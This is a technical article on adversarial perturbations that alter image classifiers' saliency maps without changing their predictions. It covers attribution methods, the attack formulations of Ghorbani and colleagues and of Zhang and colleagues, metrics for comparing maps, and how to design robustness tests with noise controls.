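# Input perturbations that change saliency maps but not predictions

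## What a saliency map measures and how an input change can alter it

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a machine-learning model's prediction depended on. For an image classifier, it is usually a heatmap over the photograph, bright where the pixels mattered to the prediction and dark where they didn't. An attribution method computes the map by taking a trained model and a single input and giving each input feature (here, each pixel) a score for its part in the prediction. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and auditors use them to check what a model relies on. Both uses assume that two photographs that look identical to people and get the same predicted label will also get roughly the same map.

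An input change can often alter a saliency map without altering the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took a photograph that a standard image classifier correctly labels as a trailer truck. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is very hard to see. The classifier still returned "trailer truck", but the bright area of the saliency map moved to a cloud above the truck, which they had picked in advance. The same thing happened with all three attribution methods they tried. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit this work as the first adversarial attack on explanation methods.

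### Maps built from gradients

Write $f(x)$ for the model's logit for the predicted class, meaning the raw score before the model converts its scores to probabilities, and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for the features of the input $x$. The simplest map is the gradient of that score:

$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The entry for pixel $i$ is the rate at which the logit rises when that pixel gets very slightly brighter and the other pixels stay fixed. Many implementations plot the absolute value. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each map by its sum, so making the whole map fainter doesn't help an attack, which has to move importance from some pixels to others.

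A gradient describes the model only very close to $x$, so it can understate a feature's importance even without an attacker. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, so the feature matters. But the curve has flattened by $x = 1$, an effect usually called saturation, and the gradient there is only 0.034.

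Gradient times input multiplies each gradient entry by the feature's value:

$$\text{GradientInput}_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the exact contribution of each pixel, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. This does not correct for saturation, since a pixel value of 1 times a gradient of 0.034 is still 0.034.

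Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. It needs a reference input $x'$, a neutral starting point such as an all-black image, and it averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

On the saturated curve, with a reference of 0, this recovers the full 0.993. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points along the line. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) cites a recommended range of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

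The choice of reference affects the map. A black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even when those pixels are part of the object, as in a photograph of a blackbird. Sarpong and Commey work out a simpler case, the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets a score of one half, and with (1, 0), the second feature gets the full score of 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so a test of whether an input change alters the map has to hold the reference fixed. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of the input change from the effect of a different reference.

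SmoothGrad goes back to the plain gradient and averages it over $N$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_n$ added:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_n), \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Dombrowski and colleagues give 10 to 50 as the typical number of copies. With enough copies, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the original model's output averaged over the noise. This does not hold for versions of the method that average absolute values. A larger $\sigma$ blurs the model more, which makes the map steadier but a less exact description of the original model at $x$.

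### Maps built by propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also work backward from the output to the pixels, but they use their own propagation rules instead of the ordinary gradient.

DeepLIFT runs the network once on a reference input and once on the actual input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. It then distributes the difference in the final score, layer by layer, in proportion to those differences. If going from the reference to the input raises a neuron's incoming signal by 4 and its output by 2, the common "Rescale" rule passes credit through that neuron at a rate of 2/4, regardless of the neuron's slope at the input. A neuron whose slope is near zero at the input therefore still receives credit for the change in its output. As with integrated gradients, the pixel scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

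Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts by assigning an amount of "relevance" to the output neuron for the predicted class. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its activation, and the process repeats until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. LRP has several rules for measuring contributions. Dombrowski and colleagues count only positive weights in the layers above the first, and use a separate rule at the pixel layer because brightness has a minimum and a maximum.

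These methods are more closely related to gradient methods than they appear. Sarpong and Commey list the known equivalences, including that a common version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input on a network of ReLU units without bias terms. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) A perturbation that changes gradient times input on such a network therefore changes this version of LRP by the same amount. LIME and SHAP need separate treatment because they can score features from the model's outputs on altered inputs, without using gradients.

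### The attack as an optimization problem

Let $I(x)$ be the map for input $x$, and let $D$ measure how different two maps are. It might count, for instance, how many of the $k$ highest-scored pixels drop out of the top $k$. Ghorbani and colleagues look for a change $\delta$ to the input that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{Prediction}(x+\delta) = \text{Prediction}(x)$$

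$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. For the truck photograph, $\varepsilon$ was 8 brightness levels. The attacker may not change the model's weights.

This is the untargeted form, where the new map only has to differ from the old one. In the targeted form, the attacker chooses a target map $h^t$ or region beforehand and minimizes the new map's distance to it, as in the cloud example.

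A prediction can stay the same in more than one sense. The constraint above covers only the label, so a perturbation could in principle halve the model's confidence and still qualify. Ghorbani and colleagues report that confidence did not change significantly in their experiments, although the constraint would allow it to. Dombrowski and colleagues also require the model's output for every class to stay approximately constant. This makes the test cleaner, because a change in the model's prediction can't explain the new map if the outputs barely move.

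### The smallest example

A model that outputs the larger of its two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, is enough to show the effect. It outputs 1.00 for both of the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). Each feature differs by 0.01 between the two inputs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the 255 levels, well within the budget of 8.

| Attribution method | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
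|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1, many copies | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The gradient row depends on which variable is larger. At the first input, $x_1$ is larger, so the output changes with $x_1$ and small changes in $x_2$ have no effect. At the second input, $x_2$ is larger, so only small changes in $x_2$ affect the output.

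Integrated gradients does no better, even though it averages the gradient over a whole line of points, because the line stays on one side of the boundary. Every point between (0, 0) and (1.00, 0.99) has the form $(1.00t,\ 0.99t)$, and $x_1$ is larger at all of them except the starting point. The gradient along the line is therefore (1, 0), and so is its average. The scores sum to 1.00 at both inputs, as completeness requires, so both maps would pass a completeness check.

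Replacing 0.99 with 0.999999 makes the change to the input ten thousand times smaller, but the map still flips completely. No constant limits how far the map can move per unit of input change, which means the map is not Lipschitz continuous. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can fail in this way, and another class for which it cannot. The comparison table of Sarpong and Commey marks integrated gradients as continuous in the input, which is true for a model whose gradient is itself continuous but not for the maximum function.

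The maximum function equals $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so it is built from weighted sums and a ReLU, which also make up most of an ordinary image network. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the output is linear and the gradient is constant. A small step across a border can change the gradient abruptly while barely changing the output. A real network has many borders, and crossing one usually causes a much smaller change in the gradient than the complete reversal in the toy case. How much a small step can change the saliency map then depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient's direction turns.

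SmoothGrad is fairly stable in this example. Its noisy copies of the input fall on both sides of the border, so each feature gets close to half the credit and the scores move by about 0.06 instead of 1. This near-even split also seems closer to what a person would want to know. The gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is correct for infinitesimal changes, but someone who saw only its value, (1, 0), could not tell that raising $x_2$ by about 0.01 would shift all the credit to it.

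The problem remains open for integrated gradients on real networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) start from the observation that imperceptible input changes can drastically alter the method's maps while predictions stay the same. They say that averaging along the path removes only some of the gradient's irregularity (*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*).

### Neighboring attacks

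Several other attacks involve the same ingredients (an input, a model, a prediction, a map), and it is easy to confuse them.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Prediction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | One input | Changes | Unconstrained |
| Prediction-preserving attack | One input | Stays | Changes |
| Model manipulation | The model's weights | Stays, across the data | Changes |
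| Reverse attack | One input | Changes | Stays |

The ordinary adversarial example is the oldest of these. A small perturbation makes the classifier return the wrong label, and the attacker doesn't care how the saliency map changes.

In model manipulation, the attacker fine-tunes the network instead of changing the input, so that its predictions stay about the same across a whole dataset while its explanations change. Baniecki and Biecek's survey uses separate notation for model manipulation and input attacks. Misleading maps from a retrained model are little evidence of how models behave when nobody has tampered with them, whereas an input attack works on the model as it is. The survey also covers backdoors, which combine the two methods. The attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger pattern in an input later sets off the manipulated behavior.

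The reverse attack comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Earlier researchers had hoped that saliency maps could expose adversarial examples, because an image doctored to fool the classifier tends to produce a map visibly unlike the original's. Zhang's team set out to defeat that check. Their attack minimizes a sum of two losses within a fixed budget:

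$$\min_{x} \; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x), m_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output and $x_\circ$ is the original image. The first loss moves the prediction toward a wrong class $c_t$, and the second moves the map $g(x)$ toward a target $m_t$. Using the original image's map as the target keeps the explanation looking normal. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

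They tested the attack on two ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified images for each and four kinds of explanation method. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in at least 96 percent of cases for every combination of classifier and explanation method. To compare maps, they thresholded each one into a highlighted region and divided the area two regions share by the area they cover together. This overlap averaged above 0.5 for all four methods. The evidence was weakest for the plain gradient map, which the new attack kept only somewhat closer to the original than an ordinary adversarial example did.

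The toy model also shows why this is possible. At (1.00, 0.50), the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0). Raising the first feature to 1.50 increases the output by half but leaves the gradient unchanged, because a map built from gradients doesn't measure the level of the output. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their attacks succeed because the map and the prediction are partly independent in this way, which they call the prediction-interpretation gap. An attacker can exploit this gap by changing either the map or the prediction while holding the other fixed.

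### Acting on the map

Zhang and colleagues also ran their attack on a competition-winning classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into seven disease categories, and the maps again stayed close to the originals. The prediction-preserving attack raises a different concern in medicine. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a model that labels a pathology image as malignant, and a clinician who uses the section highlighted on the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a visually identical image got the same label but a map that highlighted a different section, the clinician would take the biopsy from a different place. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that such attacks might be especially hard to detect because anyone who monitors only the model's labels would notice nothing.

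The example is hypothetical, and it assumes an attacker who can alter the image before it reaches the model and who, for the attacks above, has access to the model's internals. Such an attacker could presumably target the diagnosis directly. If the clinician acts only on the label and ignores the map, changing the map does no harm.

A clinician who acts on a saliency map has reason to care about small input changes even if nobody is attacking. Two scanners will rarely produce identical pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues mention measurement bias as another possible source of small systematic changes. Whether this ordinary variation changes a map much is a separate empirical question, because an attack searches for the most damaging change within a size limit, while scanner variation isn't chosen to alter the map. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to apply random changes of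 the same size and measure how much the map still changes.

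## Setting up the test: what stays fixed, what counts as small, and how two maps are compared

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which part of the model's output must stay fixed, how large the input change may be, how much access to the model the attack may use, and how to score the difference between two maps. These choices can change whether the same map passes the test.

### What must stay fixed

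The loosest rule requires only that the label stay the same, so the model's confidence can change. Baniecki and Biecek define the attack more strictly, requiring similar predictions, $f(x) \approx f(x')$. The difference matters because when the confidence changes too, a change in the map may reflect a real change in the evidence.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two classes and computes its logit by multiplying each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight and adding the results. Region A of the image has 1,000 dark pixels, each with brightness 0.04 and weight 0.05. Region B has 1,000 mid-gray pixels, each with brightness 0.5 and weight 0.002. The attacker darkens every pixel in region A by 0.03, which is just under 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

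| | Original image | Region A darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, each pixel in A | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient times input, each pixel in B | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The label is the same, but the 1,000 highest-scored pixels are now all in region B instead of region A. Gradient times input gives exact contributions for a linear model, so the second map is as correct as the first. A test that holds only the label fixed would still count this as a successful attack.

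Fixing the logit excludes this change. Brightening region B within the same limit of 0.03 per pixel can add at most 0.06 to the logit, so region A could darken by only about 0.001, which barely affects the map.

The logit rule is also incomplete, because probabilities depend on all the logits. A three-class model with logits 5, 2 and 2 gives the first class a probability of 0.91. If only the second logit changes, rising to 4.5, that probability falls to 0.60. Fixing the whole probability vector prevents this, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a map of one logit could still change for a good reason. For such a map, the cleanest rule is probably to fix both the logit and the probability vector, within a stated tolerance. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) responds to a related worry with a metric meant to separate wrong explanations from accurate explanations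 of a poorly trained model.

### What counts as small

The per-pixel limit $\varepsilon$ caps each pixel's change separately. A Euclidean bound instead limits the total change, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

Neither number measures visibility. A color image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 brightness values. Changing all of them by 8 levels produces a faint grain and a Euclidean distance of 12.3. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white gives a distance of 12.1, but the square is easy to see. A per-pixel limit would rule out the square, but it allows the same 8 levels of grain in a clear sky as in a lawn, where the grain is much harder to see. Distances can also be too strict. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet pixels along sharp edges may change by 100 levels or more.

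The structural similarity index (SSIM) gets closer to what people notice. It compares two images $a$ and $b$ one small window at a time and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ (usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on a 0-to-1 scale) prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If random noise of plus or minus 8 levels leaves the mean unchanged, a perfectly flat window scores about 0.48, while a strongly textured window (standard deviation 0.2) scores about 0.99. SSIM is a formula, so the only direct way to check that a change is invisible is to show people both images.

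Budgets for "imperceptible" changes vary widely, and some allow visible ones. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) allow changes of up to 8 levels per pixel for photographs of flowers and traffic signs. They allow 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 25 levels, for the small clothing images of Fashion MNIST, and 0.3, or about 76 levels, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A 76-level change would be plain to see on the digits' black background.

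A tester can also restrict where and how the input changes. Noppel's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), describes masks that keep some features fixed, and universal perturbations, where one pattern has to work on every input.

### What the tester can use

Noppel calls an attacker white-box if they know the model and black-box if they don't. A test report should state separately whether the attacker also knows the attribution method and its settings. The two terms can cause confusion because they also describe attribution methods. LIME is a black-box method because it needs only the model's outputs, but a tester may still use the model's weights to attack it.

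The attacker's access to the model matters most when an attack fails. An attacker with weights and gradients can calculate which small change will move the map furthest. One who sees only outputs has to estimate this from repeated queries, so a failure may only mean the search was weak. A successful black-box attack, though, is stronger evidence of a practical threat, since an outsider could carry it out. Baniecki and Biecek note that such attacks exist.

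Noppel classifies attackers by their goal and by what they can change (the input, the training data, the model or the whole system). Besides the prediction-preserving attack and the reverse attack, the thesis includes the dual attack, which changes both prediction and map, and the explanation-only attack, which changes the map without constraining the prediction. A tester who never checks the outputs is in effect running an explanation-only attack. Noppel also adds "semitargeted" attacks to the targeted and untargeted forms. In a semitargeted attack, the target depends on the input's own map and could be, for example, its inverse. For a single image, a semitargeted attack is the same as a targeted one.

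The thesis also defines what passing would mean. In one common version, a map is robust around $x$ if the following holds for every other input $x'$:

$$d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \text{Class}(x')=\text{Class}(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; D\big(I(x),\, \gamma I(x')\big) \le \eta \ \text{ for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $d$ is the distance between inputs and $\eta$ is the largest acceptable distance between maps. The factor $\gamma$ removes differences in overall scale. One counterexample refutes this property, but a failed attack does not prove it. The condition covers only the label, so it has the same problem as the linear model above.

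A Lipschitz condition is stricter because it replaces $\eta$ with $K\,d(x,x')$, so the allowed difference between the maps shrinks as the inputs get closer. If $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maps can differ by at most 0.5. Meeting a fixed limit $\eta$ does not guarantee that a Lipschitz condition holds. In the earlier example of the maximum of two features, the two gradient maps are 1.41 apart, which is within a limit of $\eta = 1.5$, but no value of $K$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Noppel finds that different authors use "attributional robustness" for both kinds of condition, so results under that name may not be comparable.

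Noppel points out that a defender who enforces any of these stability conditions also helps the reverse attack, which relies on a stable map.

### Scores for comparing two maps

Let $a$ and $b$ be the maps before and after the input change, each with $d$ features.

- Top-k overlap is $|S_k \cap T_k| / k$, where $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scored features in $a$ and $b$.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight-line relationship: $\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$ divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}$.
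- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means, $a \cdot b \,/\, (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the features' ranks.
- Kendall correlation compares features in pairs. It is the number of pairs that both maps rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with a correction for ties).
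- SSIM applies to maps exactly as it does to images.
- Center-of-mass shift is the distance between the two maps' average pixel positions, each weighted by the scores. It needs non-negative scores.

Top-k overlap depends heavily on $k$. Two unrelated maps of $d$ pixels overlap by $k/d$ on average, which is 0.13 for the top 100 of MNIST's 784 pixels and 0.02 for the top 1,000 pixels of a 227-by-227 image. A tester can report several cutoffs to avoid relying on one. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, compares attributions between models at the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent of features. The rank correlations need no cutoff, but they weight the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels as heavily as the order of the important ones.

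Most of these scores also don't reflect how far the important pixels move within the image. Suppose every row of a 6-by-6 map is 0 1 0 0 0 0, so that the important pixels form a vertical line in the second column. If one input change moves the line to the third column and another moves it to the sixth, most of these scores are the same for both changes.

| Score | Line moves one place | Line moves four places |
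|---|---|---|
| Top-6 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| SSIM, whole grid as one window | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Center-of-mass shift | 1 pixel | 4 pixels |

Top-k overlap falls to zero when a line moves by one pixel, a change a viewer would hardly notice on a full-size photograph. Only the center-of-mass shift distinguishes the two cases, but it can't distinguish a single bright spot in the middle of an image from two bright spots at opposite edges, because both have the same center.

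### The case for tolerating small shifts

Kamath and colleagues argue that scores like top-k overlap make maps look more fragile than they are. They propose counting a pixel as preserved if it lands near its old position. Let $N_w(S)$ be all positions within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. Their two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}$$

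Precision is the share of old top pixels with a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels with an old top pixel nearby. At $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary overlap. At $w = 1$, the line that moved one place scores 1 on both, and the line that moved four places scores 0. For rank correlations, they average each map over the same small windows before ranking the pixels.

They tested integrated gradients on normally trained models, using the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues that directly lowers top-$k$ overlap, and compared that attack with random noise under the same per-pixel limit. They set $k$ to 100 for the two MNIST sets and 1,000 for the flower photographs.

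| Dataset | Input change | Top-k overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | Attack | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| MNIST, w = 1 | Noise | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Fashion MNIST, w = 1 | Attack | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Fashion MNIST, w = 1 | Noise | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Flower, w = 2 | Attack | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Flower, w = 2 | Noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Fashion MNIST supports their argument well, because the attack removed more than half of the top pixels but nearly all the replacements were beside old ones. MNIST is less clear, because the attack moved much of the importance somewhere new. Kamath and colleagues emphasize the precision of 0.94, but the recall means that 38 percent of the new top pixels had no old one beside them. On the flower photographs, the attack moved most of the map even by the tolerant scores.

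They also ran a survey that showed people a flower image with two maps, one from the original and one from a noisy or attacked version. By their count, 70 percent of responses agreed with the tolerant score and 30 percent with top-k overlap. This is weak evidence, because they counted a response as agreeing with the tolerant score even if it called the maps dissimilar but related to the image, or preferred the map from the altered image.

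Tolerance can hide real changes. Kamath and colleagues prove that raising $w$ never lowers the score, so a tester who picks $w$ after seeing the results can make a map look more stable. A larger $w$ also raises the score that unrelated maps get by chance. Two random sets of 100 pixels in an MNIST image overlap by 0.13 on average, but they score about 0.7 at $w = 1$. The chance score is lower for real maps because important pixels usually cluster, but a score with tolerance still means little unless the chance level is reported too.

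The problem gets worse with their second proposal, which spreads out the top pixels because an image may have several important parts while the ordinary top 1,000 pixels all sit in one of them. It picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes its neighbors from selection, and repeats until it has $k$ pixels. Recall on the attacked flower images then rises from 0.41 to 0.95. But 1,000 windows of 25 pixels can cover up to 25,000 pixels, and these images have only 16,384. The neighborhoods of the spread-out pixels can therefore cover most of the image, which makes a high score hard to avoid.

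The attack in the table was also designed to lower ordinary overlap. Kamath and colleagues tried changing it to lower tolerant precision instead, but it became weaker by both scores. They conclude that attacking tolerant scores may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone develops a good attack on tolerant scores, a high tolerant score is only limited evidence of stability.

Tolerance is also specific to images, since columns in a table have no meaningful neighbors. Even in images, a small shift can matter, as three pixels in a medical scan could cross the border of a small lesion. It seems best to fix $w$ in advance and also report the result at $w = 0$.

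### Why every test needs a noise control

The noise rows in the table above roughly show how much of each attack's score comes from the adversary's choice of change. On Fashion MNIST, the attack lowered the overlap from 1 to 0.38, and noise alone lowered it to 0.54, a drop about three-quarters as large. Noise produced about half of the attack's drop on MNIST and about a fifth on the flower photographs, though the two MNIST sets had much larger budgets.

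Kamath and colleagues go further and say that random noise can look as strong as an established attack under the usual scores. Their results only partly support this. The top-k attack changed maps more than noise did on all three datasets in the table and on ImageNet. But another attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which shifts the map's center of mass, left an overlap of 0.56 on Fashion MNIST, slightly higher than the 0.54 under noise. If only the 0.56 were reported, readers could not tell that noise does just as much damage.

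They also tried adding one fixed noise pattern to every image. On MNIST, this lowered the overlap to 0.59, compared with 0.75 for fresh noise on each image, but on traffic signs and flowers it changed the maps less than fresh noise did. On Fashion MNIST, the fixed pattern changed the maps slightly more as measured by overlap (0.53 against 0.54), but less as measured by Spearman correlation (0.72 against 0.68).

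The noise has to match the attack in more than its per-pixel limit. Noise drawn evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a Euclidean length about 42 percent shorter than a change of exactly $\pm\varepsilon$ at every pixel, so it is a weak comparison for an attack that uses its full budget. Kamath and colleagues use noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ at every pixel. The noisy images must also meet the same condition on the model's output as the attacked images. Since an attack keeps the most damaging change it finds, it is useful to compare it with the worst of many noise draws as well as the average.

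Some attribution methods can give a different map even when the input doesn't change. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports that changing only a random seed can change the explanation, and that average accuracy scores over a dataset don't reveal this sensitivity. For a method that uses random sampling, such as SmoothGrad, a tester should also run the method several times on the unchanged image and measure how much the maps differ.

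## Untargeted attacks on image saliency maps

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the untargeted attack algorithm that later researchers have reused on newer networks. They also compared its effect with that of random noise.

### The attack, step by step

The attacker first chooses a dissimilarity function $D$, which grows as the new map moves away from the old one. Top-k overlap can't fill this role directly. It is a count, so most tiny changes to the image leave it the same, and it gives no hint about which way to move each pixel. The top-k attack uses a smooth substitute:

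$$D_{\text{top-}k}(x_t, x) = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x)_i$$

Here $x_t$ is the original image, $B$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored pixels in its map, and $I(x)$ is the current image's map, scaled as before to sum to 1. A higher $D$ does not guarantee a lower overlap. If a four-pixel map changes from (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.30, 0.26, 0.24, 0.20), the same two pixels still rank highest, even though their combined score falls by a fifth.

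The center-of-mass attack tries to move the map's average position as far as possible:

$$D_{\text{center}}(x_t, x) = \|C(x) - C(x_t)\|_2, \qquad C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I(x)_{i,j}\,(i, j)$$

The distance between the two centers has no gradient at the starting image, where they coincide, so an implementation has to change the image slightly before the first step. A third choice of $D$, the total score inside a chosen region, gives a targeted attack.

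The rest of the algorithm is the same for every $D$:

1. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel of the current image.
2. Move each pixel up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, following the sign of its gradient entry: $x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x D)$.
3. Clip the result, so that any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value returns to the limit.
4. After $P$ steps, look back over all the images produced along the way and return the one with the largest $D$ whose label is unchanged.

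The attack uses only the gradient's sign because the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing a pixel with a weak effect on $D$ by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of 0.5 brightness levels each. If a pixel can change by at most 8 levels, one that keeps moving in the same direction reaches that limit after 16 steps, which leaves many steps for revising earlier changes. The algorithm checks the label only when choosing which image to return, so the label doesn't affect the steps.

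### Why the attack stalls on ReLU networks

Attacking a gradient map requires the logit's second derivative, because the map is itself a first derivative. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so this second derivative is zero almost everywhere. For a plain gradient map, $\nabla_x D$ is then zero too, and the attack never changes the image, even if the image is very close to a boundary where the map would change abruptly.

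The attack only partly stalls with integrated gradients, because that map also contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which changes with the pixel's brightness. The attack can still exploit this factor, but it doesn't account for how the gradients along the path will change.

Ghorbani and colleagues solve the problem by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while they compute the attack:

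$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$, while the slope of softplus rises gradually, and more steeply for larger $\beta$. The second derivative of softplus is positive everywhere and peaks at $\beta/4$ at zero. The attacker replaces the ReLUs with softplus, keeps the weights the same, and uses this smooth copy of the network only to find the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the resulting images also work against the original ReLU network.

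The maximum of two features, $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, shows how this works. At (1.00, 0.99) the original model's gradient map is (1, 0), but the gradient of $D$ for the top-1 attack is (0, 0), which gives the attack no direction to move in. In a softplus copy with $\beta = 100$, the map is (0.73, 0.27) and the gradient of $D$ is about (−20, 20), so the attack lowers the first feature and raises the second. After three steps of 0.002, each about half a brightness level, it reaches (0.994, 0.996). There the original model's map is (0, 1), while its output has only fallen from 1.000 to 0.996.

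With $\beta = 10{,}000$, the copy is almost identical to the original model, but its second derivative at the starting point is around $10^{-40}$ and the attack stalls again. A very small $\beta$ gives useful slopes further from the border but makes the copy behave less like the original. A tester whose attack fails should probably try several values before calling the map stable, and should always score the result on the original network.

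Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid the substitution by explaining the log-probability of a class instead of its logit. If $z_j$ are the logits and $p_j$ the probabilities, the gradient for class $c$ is

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

Inside a linear region, the logit gradients are constant but the probabilities vary with the input, so the second derivative is generally not zero. This lets the tester attack the network exactly as it runs in practice. However, within a region, this map can change only when the probabilities change, so the attack gets its directions entirely from shifts in the prediction, which a prediction-preserving attack is supposed to avoid.

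### Results on SqueezeNet

Ghorbani and colleagues' main experiment used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, that SqueezeNet classified correctly. SqueezeNet is a convolutional network from 2016 that is small and dated by current standards. They attacked plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with perturbations of up to 8 levels, and measured top-1,000 overlap and Spearman correlation.

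The top-k and center-of-mass attacks both changed all three kinds of map far more than random noise did. They had similar effects on overlap and rank correlation, but the center-of-mass attack produced the larger visible change. In a smaller run on 100 images, the attack also worked on deep Taylor decomposition, a propagation method related to LRP.

Integrated gradients were the hardest maps to attack, whether measured by overlap, rank correlation or center-of-mass shift. This may be partly because, when the attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the reference to the image moves by only $t\delta$. Gradients near the reference therefore hardly change, and the average point on the path moves half as far as the image does. Attacking integrated gradients also takes a lot of computation. Ghorbani and colleagues computed each map from 100 gradients, so each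 step of the attack had to differentiate through all 100.

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with their own small convolutional network, which reached 73 percent accuracy. The attacks again changed the saliency maps more than noise did, and integrated gradients was again the most robust method. The maps changed less than on ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to CIFAR-10 images having fewer input features.

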